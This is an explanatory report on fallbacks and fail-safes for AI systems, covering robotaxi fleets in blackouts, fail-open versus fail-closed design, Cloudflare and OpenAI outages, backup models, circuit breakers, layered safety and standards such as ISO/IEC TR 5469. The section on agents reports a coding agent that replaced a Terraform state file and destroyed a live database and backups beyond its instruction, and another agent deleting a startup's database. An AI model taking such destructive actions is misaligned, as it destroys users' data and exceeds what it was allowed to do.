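A car that can make its own decisions doesn't need a network connection or an available remote assistant. The final draft of a mandatory Chinese safety standard, completed in June 2026, partly requires this. According to 凤凰网, the onboard system must choose a reasonable response by itself if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

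Companies have remote assistants confirm an unsure car's decision because the car may be wrong. Suppose that in a blackout like San Francisco's, the cars make 7,000 crossings and are unsure at one in 20 of them, or 350. If a remote assistant would prevent one serious mistake in every 10,000 such cases, dropping the check would cause about one serious mistake in 29 such blackouts. That might well be better than blocking ambulances. If the assistant would prevent one in every 100, dropping the check would cause three or four serious mistakes in a single evening. These rates are invented, and only the company has the data to measure the real ones.

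As a middle course, the car could request confirmation but turn away from the intersection and park if no answer came within perhaps 30 seconds. This requires a working driving system, because the car would still have to find a legal space and reach it safely.

Cars that make decisions on board still share one dependency, the software they all run. If that software misjudges flooded streets, every car will too.

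### Stopping in stages

If the cars can still drive, the company can take them out of service in stages. It can first keep new cars out of the affected area, then stop accepting trips, let passengers finish their rides where the roads allow, and have empty cars park out of traffic. During the December power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back to its depots in waves.

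The depots limit how fast the cars can return. If they can take in five cars a minute, for example, 800 cars need 2 hours and 40 minutes. With only the two-hour reserve in the earlier example, some cars would run out of charge before the depots could take them in. The depots may also depend on the same power supply as the traffic lights. Waymo had begun recalling cars at about 3 p.m. that day because some of its facilities had lost power.

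A staged stop would not have helped in Wuhan if the cars had lost contact with the company. Each car therefore needs to store instructions for parking when the connection drops, and the company should vary these instructions between cars so that a hundred cars don't all head for the same side street.

### Separate networks and staggered updates

A second mobile network protects against a fault at one provider. It helps less in a power cut if both providers' masts rely on the same substation, so a satellite link might be a better backup. Walker Smith raised the question of whether Waymo has such alternatives but had not asked the company. More connections would not help a car whose request has already arrived and is waiting for a free assistant.

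Staggered updates limit the damage from faulty new software. If a company with 3,000 cars installs an update on 1 percent of them first, a fault that appears within a day stops 30 cars instead of 3,000. The trial will probably end before revealing a fault that appears only in rare conditions, such as a citywide blackout. No public evidence links either the San Francisco or the Wuhan failure to an update, so staggering might not have prevented them. It is still worth doing because its main drawback is a delay.

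### Plans agreed with emergency services

Some cars will get stuck whatever the company does, and firefighters need a way to move them. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. San Francisco officials object that moving the cars makes their crews "default roadside assistance", and Waymo agrees that companies shouldn't rely on first responders for this.

Since July 1, 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has required companies to let first responders reach a person by phone within 30 seconds, compared with the 53 minutes it took in December. The hotline needs its own staff because the city will call during the same event that makes the cars signal for help. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) describes a federal bill that would also hold companies accountable for hotlines and training.

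Digital "avoid the area" notices could prevent some of those calls. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo in March to feed their notices directly into its software, but the company's representative would not commit to that at the hearing. These notices keep more cars from entering an area but don't remove those already stuck there, and they need a working network to reach the cars.

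A city also needs a plan for losing the service. Walker Smith and his colleague Matthew Wansley have called for emergency planning that covers lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and people who depend on automated vehicles to get around. Parking every robotaxi before a storm keeps the roads clear, but it could strand people who have no other way to leave. San Francisco can't impose such a plan because the state regulates the companies. Its mayor has asked the state to make the companies prove they are ready for large crowds and changing traffic patterns.

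Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. A useful drill would cut the cars' network connection, flood the assistants with requests and have a dispatcher call the hotline, all at once.

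## Fallbacks for online AI services

Online AI services can fail together for some of the same reasons as robotaxi fleets, because thousands of customers may depend on the same model, cloud provider or software update. A robotaxi can park when its AI fails, but a service that scores payments or answers questions can only fail open or fail closed. Failing open means that work continues without the AI or its check, while failing closed means that work stops until the AI or a substitute is available.

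### Failing open or failing closed

Suppose a payment company loses the AI component that checks payments for fraud. If it fails open, it loses the full amount, *h*, of every fraudulent payment. If it fails closed, it loses *c* in fees and goodwill on every honest payment it refuses. When a fraction *q* of payments is fraudulent, failing open is cheaper if:

q·h < (1 − q)·c

If, for example, one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and refusing an honest payment costs $2, the break-even amount is about $2,000. The company could let smaller payments through and hold larger ones. But thieves may notice that the filter is down. If they raise the share of fraud to 1 percent, the break-even amount drops to about $200, so a threshold that was sensible at the start of an outage may be far too high an hour later.

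Suppose a hospital uses an AI component to check prescriptions for wrong doses and dangerous combinations. An overdose can kill, and most tablets can wait 20 minutes, so the check should usually fail closed and hold the prescription for a pharmacist. An order for adrenaline during a cardiac arrest can't wait, so for emergency drugs the check has to fail open and let the order through. Failing closed requires enough staff. If doctors write 300 prescriptions an hour and each manual check takes three minutes, the hospital needs 15 pharmacists. With only five, the queue grows by 200 prescriptions an hour.

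### How a bot filter stopped web traffic

Programmers sometimes make this choice by accident. On November 18, 2025, a bad data file for an AI model disrupted websites around the world that use Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web traffic. The model scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot, and website owners can use the scores to block bots.

According to Cloudflare (2025), the model reads a file of "features", the traits it uses to make its prediction, and the company refreshes this file every few minutes. That morning, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed the file past the software's limit of 200.

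Cloudflare was running two generations of its traffic software. The newer one crashed and returned error pages, so it failed closed. The older one kept traffic moving but gave every request a bot score of zero, which made real visitors look like bots. Websites that used the scores to block bots turned many of those visitors away, while websites that ignored the scores were unaffected. A missing score should have its own value, so that nobody mistakes it for a real one and each website owner can choose how to treat it.

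Errors began at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. A later company post said the main failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes. The permissions change had reached only part of the database, so the system produced a mixture of good and bad files. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack.

Cloudflare (2026) has since adopted an order of preference. If new data is unreadable, the software keeps using the last version that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". If no old version is available, the software fails open or closed, as engineers have decided in advance for each case. The bot filter now fails open, because admitting some bots is better than admitting nobody. Yesterday's list of bot traits is probably still useful, but old data is less acceptable for blocking stolen cards, because the list omits every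 card stolen since it was made.

### A hierarchy of backup models

A service can often avoid both extremes by switching to a weaker model. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that the payment company Trustly uses to check for fraud. Trustly takes payments directly from bank accounts, and its models rely on data from the customer's bank. The design covers cases where the bank's data is missing or corrupted, and where the model service is down or slow.

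| Step | Trigger | What scores the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | None | The main model |
| Reduced model | A group of data is flagged as missing or unhealthy | A model trained without that group |
| Retry | The data is healthy but the main model doesn't answer in time | The main model again, or another available model |
| Built-in model | No other model is available | A small model inside the payment application |

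Suppose a bank stops sending account balances. The main model could still run with blanks in their place, but nobody could be sure how much worse its scores would be. A model trained without balances would be unaffected, and the team can measure its accuracy beforehand.

Covering every combination takes many models. With three groups of data, A, B and C, there are six possible reduced models, three that use two groups and three that use one. *N* groups give 2ᴺ − 2 models. (The paper gives *N*!, which is also 6 for three groups but is 120 for five, when the correct number is 30.) Polleti and colleagues recommend dropping models that add little. For example, if C alone predicts fraud as well as B and C together, the team can drop the model that uses both.

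The built-in model uses few inputs and little memory. It runs inside the payment application, so an outage that stops the model would normally stop payments too, and no payment should go through unchecked.

The team compared the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model catches more fraud and flags fewer honest payments. The worst reduced model scored 9.09 percent below the main model, and the built-in model scored 58.06 percent below it. The built-in model may still be much better than no model. For example, if the main model scored 0.50 and the drop is relative, the built-in model would score 0.21. Random guessing would score about 0.001 if one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent.

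Trustly reports that fewer than one payment in ten million reaches the built-in model, so this last step has had almost no use. At ten million payments a month, a one-minute outage of all the other models would send more than 200 payments to it. Polleti and colleagues don't report how much fraud got through during real failures. They also don't explain how the system recognizes corrupted data, which is difficult when the wrong values look plausible.

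### Timeouts, retries and circuit breakers

A timeout is the longest a system will wait for an answer before trying something else. Polleti and colleagues give the example of a payment that needs a score within 300 milliseconds. If the timeout is 100 milliseconds, the system can call the main model three times, but if all three calls fail, it has no time left for a fallback. It could stop after two attempts and give a reduced model the last 100 milliseconds. Alternatively, it could call both models at the same time, so that a backup score is ready. This uses more computing power, so they suggest reserving it for large payments.

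Retries help with brief glitches but can make an overload worse. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 1,200. If customers' software retries each of the 200 failures twice, up to 400 more requests arrive. Programmers make the software wait longer after each failure and add a random delay, called jitter, so that the retries don't all arrive at once. After Cloudflare restored its bot file, a backlog of login attempts and retries slowed its customer dashboard for another 50 minutes.

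A circuit breaker stops calls to a failing service. Ganglani (2026), in *ChatGPT Down?*, a software engineer's guide to AI outages, recommends using circuit breakers along with jitter and a second provider. A breaker typically works as follows:

1. While calls succeed, the breaker is closed and lets them through.
2. If too many calls fail, perhaps half of the last 100, it opens. New requests then go straight to the fallback.
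3. After a pause of perhaps 30 seconds, it lets a few test calls through.
4. If those succeed, it closes again. If they fail, it stays open for another pause.

The terms are confusing because an open breaker blocks calls, while a service that fails open lets work through. If 50 requests arrive each second and each hangs for 10 seconds before timing out, 500 are waiting at any moment and using up memory and connections. Opening the breaker reduces that number to almost zero. But most breakers count only errors and slow answers, so the zero scores from Cloudflare's older software would not have opened one.

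A breaker also does little for users without a fallback. During an OpenAI outage on July 25, 2026, users saw an error label ending in "circuit_open", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026). The label suggests a breaker had cut off an internal service. OpenAI (2026) traced the outage to an incompatible configuration update that disrupted a service used for login and other functions. Users got an error message instead of a long wait, but they still couldn't use the product.

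An outage six days earlier shows how an overload can spread even when there is spare capacity elsewhere. Maintenance disabled one copy of a database behind OpenAI's identity service, and the remaining capacity in that region could not carry the load. According to ilert's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary by a company that sells incident-management software, the slowdown made caches of recent answers less effective, which sent even more requests to the database. Protective controls then began rejecting requests. OpenAI's automatic systems for moving traffic to other regions did not move enough of it. Recovery began only when engineers redirected traffic by hand, 38 minutes after users first saw errors. OpenAI restored full service 19 minutes later.

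### Returning to an earlier version

If an update causes the failure, the quickest remedy is often to roll back to the version that worked before. Engineers need to keep the old model together with the settings, data formats and processing code it depends on, because it may be unable to read data prepared for the new one. They can also roll back changes to the surrounding system. On July 14, 2026, OpenAI ended a ChatGPT outage of about 40 minutes by reversing a change to how it routed web traffic.

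Finding out what to reverse can take much longer than reversing it. Cloudflare's engineers began investigating at 11:32 but were not confident that the bot file was the trigger until 13:37. They finished testing an older file at 14:24 and had deployed it worldwide by 14:30. The company now releases such files gradually and reverses them automatically if measures of the network's health get worse. This works even when nobody knows the cause, because the system only has to detect that trouble began after the change. Cloudflare expects that the same fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

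A rollback does not correct decisions the faulty version has already made. If a bank's loan model wrongly refuses applicants for a week, the bank still has to find those cases and decide them again after it restores the old model. This is much easier if it recorded the model version with each decision.

Many failures come from the infrastructure that runs the model, and switching to an older model on the same broken servers would not fix them. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of failures in language-model services at Microsoft. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classified 156 serious incidents as failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, or operations. It recommends more automated switching to working capacity.

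### When the provider fails

Customers of an AI company can't repair its servers, but they can prepare a fallback. OpenAI was a Cloudflare customer, and its websites, including ChatGPT, gave widespread errors during the Cloudflare outage, from about 3:30 to 6:40 a.m. Pacific time, according to OpenAI (2025). The ChatGPT mobile apps kept working, as did the programming interface (API) that other companies' software uses to call the models, so an office that used ChatGPT in a browser could have switched to phones. OpenAI responded by planning to make its login system more resilient.

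Other organizations may have had to improvise. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for Cloudflare's customers to ask afterward, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether "just for now" services had become permanent. A company that routes visitors around Cloudflare may get its website back, but it loses Cloudflare's protection against attacks. In effect, its security filter has failed open, perhaps without anyone deciding that it should.

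How much preparation is worthwhile depends partly on which product a customer uses. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's status page showed 99.97 percent uptime for its APIs and 99.26 percent for ChatGPT. Over a 30-day month, those rates would mean about 13 minutes of downtime for the APIs and more than five hours for ChatGPT. These uptime figures are averages across customers and types of error, so a particular customer may have more or less downtime.

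A company can also switch to another provider's model. Its programmers should put a common interface between their software and the models, then test the instructions and score thresholds with each model, because a score of 0.8 from one may not mean the same as 0.8 from another. Different models can still make the same mistakes, as the experiments on backup channels showed, and their providers may rely on the same suppliers. If both providers' services had depended on the failed part of Cloudflare's network, switching between them would not have helped.

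### The AI resilience framework

Deciding which services need such preparation is the subject of Shelby's *The AI Resilience Gap*. Shelby argues that rules on trustworthy AI deal mainly with whether a system is safe, fair and well documented. A firm can satisfy them and still have no way to operate when its model provider fails. Financial firms in the UK already have to set an "impact tolerance", the most disruption each important service can bear, and the framework extends this to AI in five steps:

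1. List the AI components that each important service depends on, including those inside purchased software.
2. Classify each one by how critical it is and how easily the firm could do without it.
3. Set a limit for wrong answers as well as for downtime.
4. Provide a fallback and practice using it.
5. Add up the firm's dependence on each provider, because several minor uses may be critical together.

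Shelby calls a component "substitutable" if the firm could switch to another model or provider, "degradable" if it could fall back on something simpler, such as staff or fixed rules, and "irreducible" if it could do neither.

| Tier | Type of component | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical and irreducible | Tell the board, plan for its loss and try to create a fallback |
| 2 | Critical but degradable or substitutable | Rehearse the fallback regularly |
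| 3 | Not critical, irreducible | Watch in case it becomes critical |
| 4 | Not critical, substitutable | Ordinary monitoring |

A component can change tier even if the model doesn't change. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm uses an AI assistant for customer questions and keeps a call center that could take over, which puts the assistant in Tier 2. Suppose customers ask 1,000 questions an hour and the assistant handles 700 of them. If the firm cuts its call center staff until they can handle only the other 300, the written plan may still list the call center as the fallback, but an outage would leave 700 questions an hour unanswered, so the assistant has in effect moved to Tier 1.

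This is why Shelby's central claim is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". The people in the plan must be on the payroll, able to do the work without AI, and well practised at it. The claim fits the UK air-traffic failure, in which staff could not enter flight plans by hand nearly fast enough. Cloudflare had a similar problem, because only a handful of people could use its emergency access. After its outages, it built backup access to 18 key services and held a drill with more than 200 staff.

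The rest of the framework has less evidence behind it. Shelby's examples are invented, and the paper reports no trial in a real firm. The limit on wrong answers is hard to enforce when an outside company runs the model and can change it without notice. Keeping enough trained staff for a rare outage is expensive, so some firms may reasonably choose to accept a Tier 1 dependency. Shelby allows this if the firm makes the choice openly.

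### Agents that stop halfway

An AI agent that changes records or runs code can cause damage by stopping partway through a task. Suppose an agent is paying $40 refunds to 500 customers and loses access to its model after paying 312 of them. If it starts again from the beginning, it pays $12,480 twice, and if nobody restarts it, 188 customers get nothing. A simple classifier doesn't have this problem, because each of its answers is complete on its own.

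An outage is also more likely to interrupt a long task than a short one. The Next Web counted about 166 incidents on OpenAI's status page in roughly nine months. If they began at random times and each interrupted every task in progress, an eight-hour task would have about an 18 percent chance of interruption, compared with 0.04 percent for a one-minute exchange. The real chances are lower, since many incidents affect only some users or features.

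A checkpoint is a saved record of what the agent has finished that it can resume from. In the refund example, the agent would save each customer's number after paying that customer. It could still fail between making a payment and saving the record, so each refund also needs a unique reference that lets the payment system reject a duplicate.

An accident in February 2026 shows how cleaning up after an interrupted task can do more harm than the interruption. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026) describes using the coding agent Claude Code to set up a website. The agent ran Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a "state file". Grigorev had left that file on an old computer, so Terraform began creating everything again. He noticed and canceled the run, but it had already created some duplicates.

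He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent replaced the current file with the old one and ran Terraform's command to destroy everything listed. The old file listed the live system of his online course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups. Amazon's cloud division found a copy he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

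Fortune (2026) traces the accident to the setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev blames himself for relying too heavily on the agent. He had combined the two projects to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had advised him to keep them separate. Canceling the run was sensible, but it left old and new resources mixed together. A saved list of what the canceled run had created would have allowed a cleanup limited to those items.

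Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He also turned on deletion protection, stored backups separately and set up a daily test that restores one. These measures would protect the data even if an agent or an engineer repeated the mistake.

Designers can make an agent's actions reversible by delaying their permanent effect. After an agent deleted the startup PocketOS's database in April 2026, the cloud provider Railway recovered the data and broadened its policy of waiting 48 hours before a deletion becomes final, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot really be undone, so an agent can prepare them as drafts and complete them only after the rest of the task has succeeded.

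Access and spending limits reduce the damage when neither measure works. An agent that builds a website needs permission to create resources, but it seldom needs permission to delete a live database. If a faulty agent spends $20 a minute on advertising and nobody notices for ten hours, it wastes $12,000. A daily limit of $500 would stop it after 25 minutes. The bank or cloud provider, not the agent, should enforce the limit. The limit can also interrupt a legitimate task, so the surrounding system should check that enough of the budget remains before the agent starts a task it can't safely leave half done.

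## How the fail-safe interacts with the other safety measures

A fail-safe is one of several safety measures in a system, and each can undermine the others. For example, a spending limit that cuts off an AI agent halfway through 500 refunds prevents overspending but leaves the remaining refunds unpaid. Physical machines have the same problem. Engineers arrange safety measures in layers, so that one layer limits the harm when another fails.

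### What each layer depends on

The table shows six layers for a driverless shuttle.

| Layer | On the shuttle | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard removal | A fenced track for part of the route | A fence that stays intact |
| Reliable AI component | A model trained and tested for the route | Conditions like those in the training data |
| Monitor | Checks for missing or implausible output | Inputs that survive the AI component's failure, and a fallback that is ready |
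| Fallback | A simple controller that stops the shuttle | An alarm in time, and working brakes, steering and power |
| Independent protection | An emergency brake with its own radar | Few activations, and no other layer that can override it |
| Emergency response | Staff who help passengers and move the shuttle | An alert, and a shuttle that stays still |

Removing a hazard is usually the most dependable safety measure, because little has to work at the moment of failure. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a shuttle that runs on its own isolated track, so it doesn't need sophisticated AI to watch for other traffic. However, such a shuttle can't serve ordinary streets.

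Keeping the AI component in familiar conditions is hard because the software that checks for fog or darkness may itself use a learned model. The National Academies warn that this model's errors could also threaten safety.

Gaps appear when two teams each rely on the other's layer. The team building the AI component might accept poor detection of low objects because they expect the emergency brake to stop the shuttle. The brake team might set the brake to ignore low objects to avoid false alarms, because they expect the AI component to detect them. The shuttle then hits a pallet in the road, although both layers worked as designed. To prevent this, engineers should write down everything one layer needs from another as a requirement on that other layer, with a number where possible, such as "no more than one emergency activation in 5,000 hours".

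They also need to check that these requirements still hold once the machine is in service. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend "safety performance indicators", which are measurements that give early warning of a weak assumption. If cars are supposed to stay a meter away from pedestrians, frequent violations by one car suggest dirty or faulty sensors, while violations across the fleet that are just as frequent suggest a flaw in the design or its safety case.

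### Three patterns in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The international guide to building such layers around AI is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control and protection systems working correctly. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a presentation on a late draft, explain its three architectural patterns:

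- Backup: engineers build a safe but less capable function without AI, and a detector switches to it when conditions become unsafe. The backup can be as simple as taking no action.
- Supervision: a supervisor keeps the AI component's commands within limits known to be safe, as the speed zones did for the laboratory rover.
- Redundancy: several AI components do the same job, and a voter or similar device combines their outputs.

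Simplex combines a backup with supervision. Egawa and Mariani present redundancy as the choice when engineers have neither a backup nor known limits. Putting redundancy last makes sense because different AI models often make the same mistakes.

Suggested ways to make redundant components fail differently include varying the development team, labeling rules, problem formulation, training data, hardware, sensors, self-checks and type of AI. The experiments on backup channels provide little evidence about most of these measures.

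TR 5469 also sorts AI components by how a system uses them. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes six usage levels, from A1 to D. At level A1, the component makes automatic decisions within a safety system, while at level D it is outside the safety function and the design prevents it from interfering. A separate scale classifies the technology by whether existing safety techniques are enough to develop and review it. They are enough for Class I, only partly enough for Class II, and do not work for Class III.

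Flehmig and colleagues apply the scheme to ships refuelling with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, their AI system forecasts how the gas will spread so operators can act early. A conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves automatically once the gas reaches a flammable concentration, about 4 percent in air. The AI system has no control over the shutdown, so the team puts it at level D. Faults in the AI system's monitor or input checks might cause needless action, but they could not block the shutdown.

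However, the forecast and the shutdown use the same gas sensors. A sensor stuck at zero would give both a false reading, so a safety case could not count them as independent protection against that fault. The AI system has no connection to the valves, but a wrong forecast could delay a manual shutdown by reassuring the operator. The design is still a proposal, and the team tested its models on data from a rectangular channel, not a ship.

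### Successor documents and ISO/PAS 8800

TR 5469 offers descriptions and advice, so no one can certify a machine against it. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will have three parts. Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI component, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 examples. The comment period on a draft of Part 3 closed on April 11, 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the series as a committee draft.

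Carmakers have a more detailed document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It covers an AI component's whole life, from its safety requirements and architecture to the argument that it is safe. Manufacturers have to re-evaluate that argument periodically while the vehicles are in use. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) says ISO/PAS 8800 complements two older standards: ISO 26262, which covers faults in a vehicle's electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that prove inadequate even when nothing has broken.

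According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), AI models fall under ISO/PAS 8800, while the complete vehicle function and its non-AI parts fall under ISO 26262. A neural network and its conventional fallback would therefore come under different documents, and somebody has to check that the two sets of assumptions match.

ISO decided in February 2026 to revise the specification. On October 7, it registered projects for two parts of a full international standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 will cover definitions, and Part 2 will cover general requirements. Projects at this stage usually take years to finish, so the 2024 edition remains current.

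### How layers interfere with each other

The most obvious problem is a part that several layers share. If the shuttle's AI component, monitor and emergency brake all use one radar, a single fault in it disables all three. The failure of a shared battery can do the same. The common-cause calculation for backup channels applies to layers too. Engineers should trace each layer's sensors, power and computers back to their source to make sure that no single fault can disable both a layer and the one meant to cover for it.

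Two commands that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose a van's tires can provide 8 meters per second squared of acceleration in any direction before they slide. The fallback begins a swerve that needs 4 sideways, just as the emergency brake uses 7.5 for braking. Only √(8² − 7.5²), or about 2.8, is left for steering, so the van can't complete the swerve. To prevent this, a simple, verified component called an arbiter should sit between the layers and the motors. It should carry out one layer's whole maneuver and never combine one layer's braking with another's steering.

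The arbiter needs a rule for which layer has priority. A shuttle might receive commands from its AI component, its fallback, its emergency brake, remote staff and a passenger's stop button. Any two of these could conflict, which makes ten possible pairs. A ranking of the five sources, set in advance, covers all ten, though it may need exceptions, such as letting the shuttle finish a railway crossing before it obeys the stop button.

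Without such a ranking, designers may switch a protection off. Volvo had fitted emergency braking to the Uber test car in the fatal Arizona crash, but US accident investigators found that Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not rank the two systems' commands.

A fallback can also disable a protection unintentionally. For example, if it cuts power to a crashed computer, it may also cut off a sensor that the emergency brake needs. Engineers should list the protections that stay on in each fallback mode. A mode should turn off a protection only if it also removes the hazard that the protection guards against. A parked car, for instance, no longer needs lane keeping.

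Repeated switching often comes from thresholds that teams chose separately. Suppose the AI component follows other vehicles at a gap of 1.5 seconds, but a cautious emergency brake acts whenever the gap falls below 1.6. The brake widens the gap, the AI component closes it, and the brake acts again. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the main driving system may have to give up a safe and efficient maneuver because it would trigger the emergency system. They conclude that engineers must design the layers as a whole without losing the differences between them that make them useful. In practice, the AI team should know the brake's thresholds but not reuse its code. Setting a minimum time in each mode also helps, as does keeping the vehicle stopped after, say, three switches in a minute.

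Restarting can bring back the original fault, as it did in the UK air-traffic failure. It can also interrupt the fallback. If a watchdog restarts the shuttle's computer in 8 seconds but pulling over takes 12, the AI component could regain control partway through the maneuver and fail again. The AI component should get control back only after the shuttle has stopped, the suspect input or other cause of the failure is gone, and a self-test has succeeded.

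### Does the fail-safe reduce the total risk?

Even without such conflicts, a protection adds hazards of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system, which engineers add to deal with one hazard but which can itself fail. A fail-safe's main added hazard is often the false stop, which can throw passengers forward or cause a collision from behind. The expected number of injuries per hour is roughly:

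R = λ·h·m + s·j

The values here are illustrative:

- λ is how often the AI component fails, once in 10,000 hours.
- h is the share of failures that cause an injury if nothing intervenes, 0.5.
- m is the share of failures that the fail-safe misses, 0.1.
- s is the number of false stops per hour, 0.036, which matches the earlier monitor with one false alarm per million checks.
- j is the number of injuries per stop, 0.001.

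Over 100,000 hours, the results are as follows.

| System | Injuries from failures | Injuries from false stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fail-safe | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Fail-safe with 0.036 false stops per hour | 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Fail-safe with 0.0036 false stops per hour | 0.5 | 0.36 | about 0.9 |

The fail-safe catches 90 percent of failures but at first reduces injuries by only 18 percent. At 0.045 false stops an hour, it would do no good at all. Even a perfect detector with the original false-alarm rate would leave 3.6 injuries, so the designers would gain far more by reducing false stops than by catching the last tenth of failures. (Justified stops can injure people too, but there are only nine of them, which adds about 0.01.)

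If the AI component improves, the original fail-safe can cause more injuries than it prevents. When the component fails only once in 100,000 hours, the system causes 0.5 injuries without a fail-safe and about 3.7 with the original one, almost all from false stops. A fail-safe that was useful for an early version of the component may therefore need a stricter alarm threshold or a gentler response for a later version.

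Extra layers need the same check. Suppose the designers add an emergency brake to a shuttle that has the better fail-safe in the table, and the brake makes 0.002 false stops an hour, which cause 0.2 injuries. If the brake prevents 80 percent of the injuries that the fail-safe misses, total injuries fall from 0.86 to 0.66. If it shares the fail-safe's sensors and prevents only 20 percent, total injuries rise from 0.86 to 0.96.

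These totals count all injuries equally. If failures tend to kill people and false stops mostly bruise them, the fail-safe is more valuable than the totals indicate. A designer could weight injuries by severity, but someone would then have to decide how many bruises are as bad as a death.

### Can the AI component remain unproven?

The calculation requires a failure rate for the AI component, which is hard to establish. Some engineers prefer to avoid needing one by relying on a strong safety layer that contains no AI. In what Bloomfield and Rushby call a pure "dependability" perspective, the safety case does not rely on the AI component behaving well.

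The clearest example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Nobody has to prove anything about the neural network that normally flies the drone. Engineers can therefore replace the network without repeating the main safety argument, provided that the new one can't interfere with the two conventional systems.

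The opposing view is that the AI component needs its own failure limit. A new international standard for AI in cars, which experts from China and the United States are leading, is to set numerical safety indicators. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, says automated driving may have at most one failure per 10,000 operating hours and that engineers must divide this allowance among the AI subsystems. The broadcaster CRI reported this in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026). The project has just begun, so the final text may differ.

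One argument for a limit is that even a strong safety layer sometimes fails. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a target for self-driving cars of one death per billion miles, or roughly one per ten million hours. Suppose an emergency layer fails once in 10,000 demands, and each of those failures kills someone. The car meets the target if the AI component makes a dangerous error no more than once in 1,000 hours. If it makes one every hour, someone dies every 10,000 hours, a thousand times the target rate.

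The emergency layer still makes the limit much easier to demonstrate. About 3,000 hours of representative driving without a dangerous error would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the AI component makes at most one such error per 1,000 hours on average. Without the emergency layer, the AI component would have to meet the limit alone, and demonstrating that would take about 30 million hours. The calculation is valid only if the emergency layer's failure rate applies to the situations in which the AI component goes wrong, and those are likely to be difficult for both.

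A safety layer may also cover only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against side-on collisions at intersections. Such a brake also wouldn't stop a robotaxi from blocking an ambulance. When no other layer covers a hazard, the system fails to handle it as often as the AI component does.

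Bloomfield and Rushby describe a reply from defenders of the strong safety layer, who hold that the many possible causes of an accident matter little at the last second because the only useful responses then are to brake or swerve. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest giving a car several conventional guards for different conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in traffic, and cameras that look further ahead and adjust speed on highways. A verified detector would choose between them. This could cover more hazards with fewer false alarms, but engineers would have to verify the detector as well as every guard.

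Bloomfield and Rushby's own layered design for cars is less extreme than the pure version, because it also requires modest confidence that the AI layers keep emergency interventions rare. This requirement seems right. The AI component can remain unproven when a conventional guard covers every serious hazard and the guard's interventions are nearly harmless, as with a robot arm in a locked cage. Neither condition holds on a public road, so engineers need a limit on the AI component's dangerous errors, though the limit can be far looser than if the component worked alone. They also have to establish that limit again after each major update, because the old model's record is weak evidence about the new one.

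## Testing and documenting a fail-safe

A fail-safe may go unused for months, so ordinary operation reveals little about whether it works. If an AI component fails once every 10,000 hours, observing 3,000 failures would take 30 million hours of operation. Engineers therefore cause failures on purpose, a practice called fault injection, and check that the monitor, the switch and the fallback all respond as designed.

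### Causing failures on purpose

A fault-injection test begins with a fault-free run. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), a paper on testing car software, calls this the "golden run". Engineers then repeat the run with a fault and compare the two. Without the golden run, they couldn't tell whether a car braked because of the fault or would have braked anyway.

Other people can repeat the test only if they know exactly what the fault was. Tsai and Hariri define each injected fault by its type, the condition that activates it, its duration, its severity and the hazard it is expected to cause. For a driverless shuttle, one entry might be "front camera fully black for 10 seconds, starting on a bend at 5 meters per second, expected to take the shuttle out of its lane".

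Testers can inject faults at four levels.

| Level | What the tester does | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Changes the model's stored numbers or replaces its output | Corrupted memory, a wrong model file, a missed object |
| Sensor | Drops, delays or distorts the data, or shifts a camera's assumed position | A loose cable, a dirty lens, a knocked camera |
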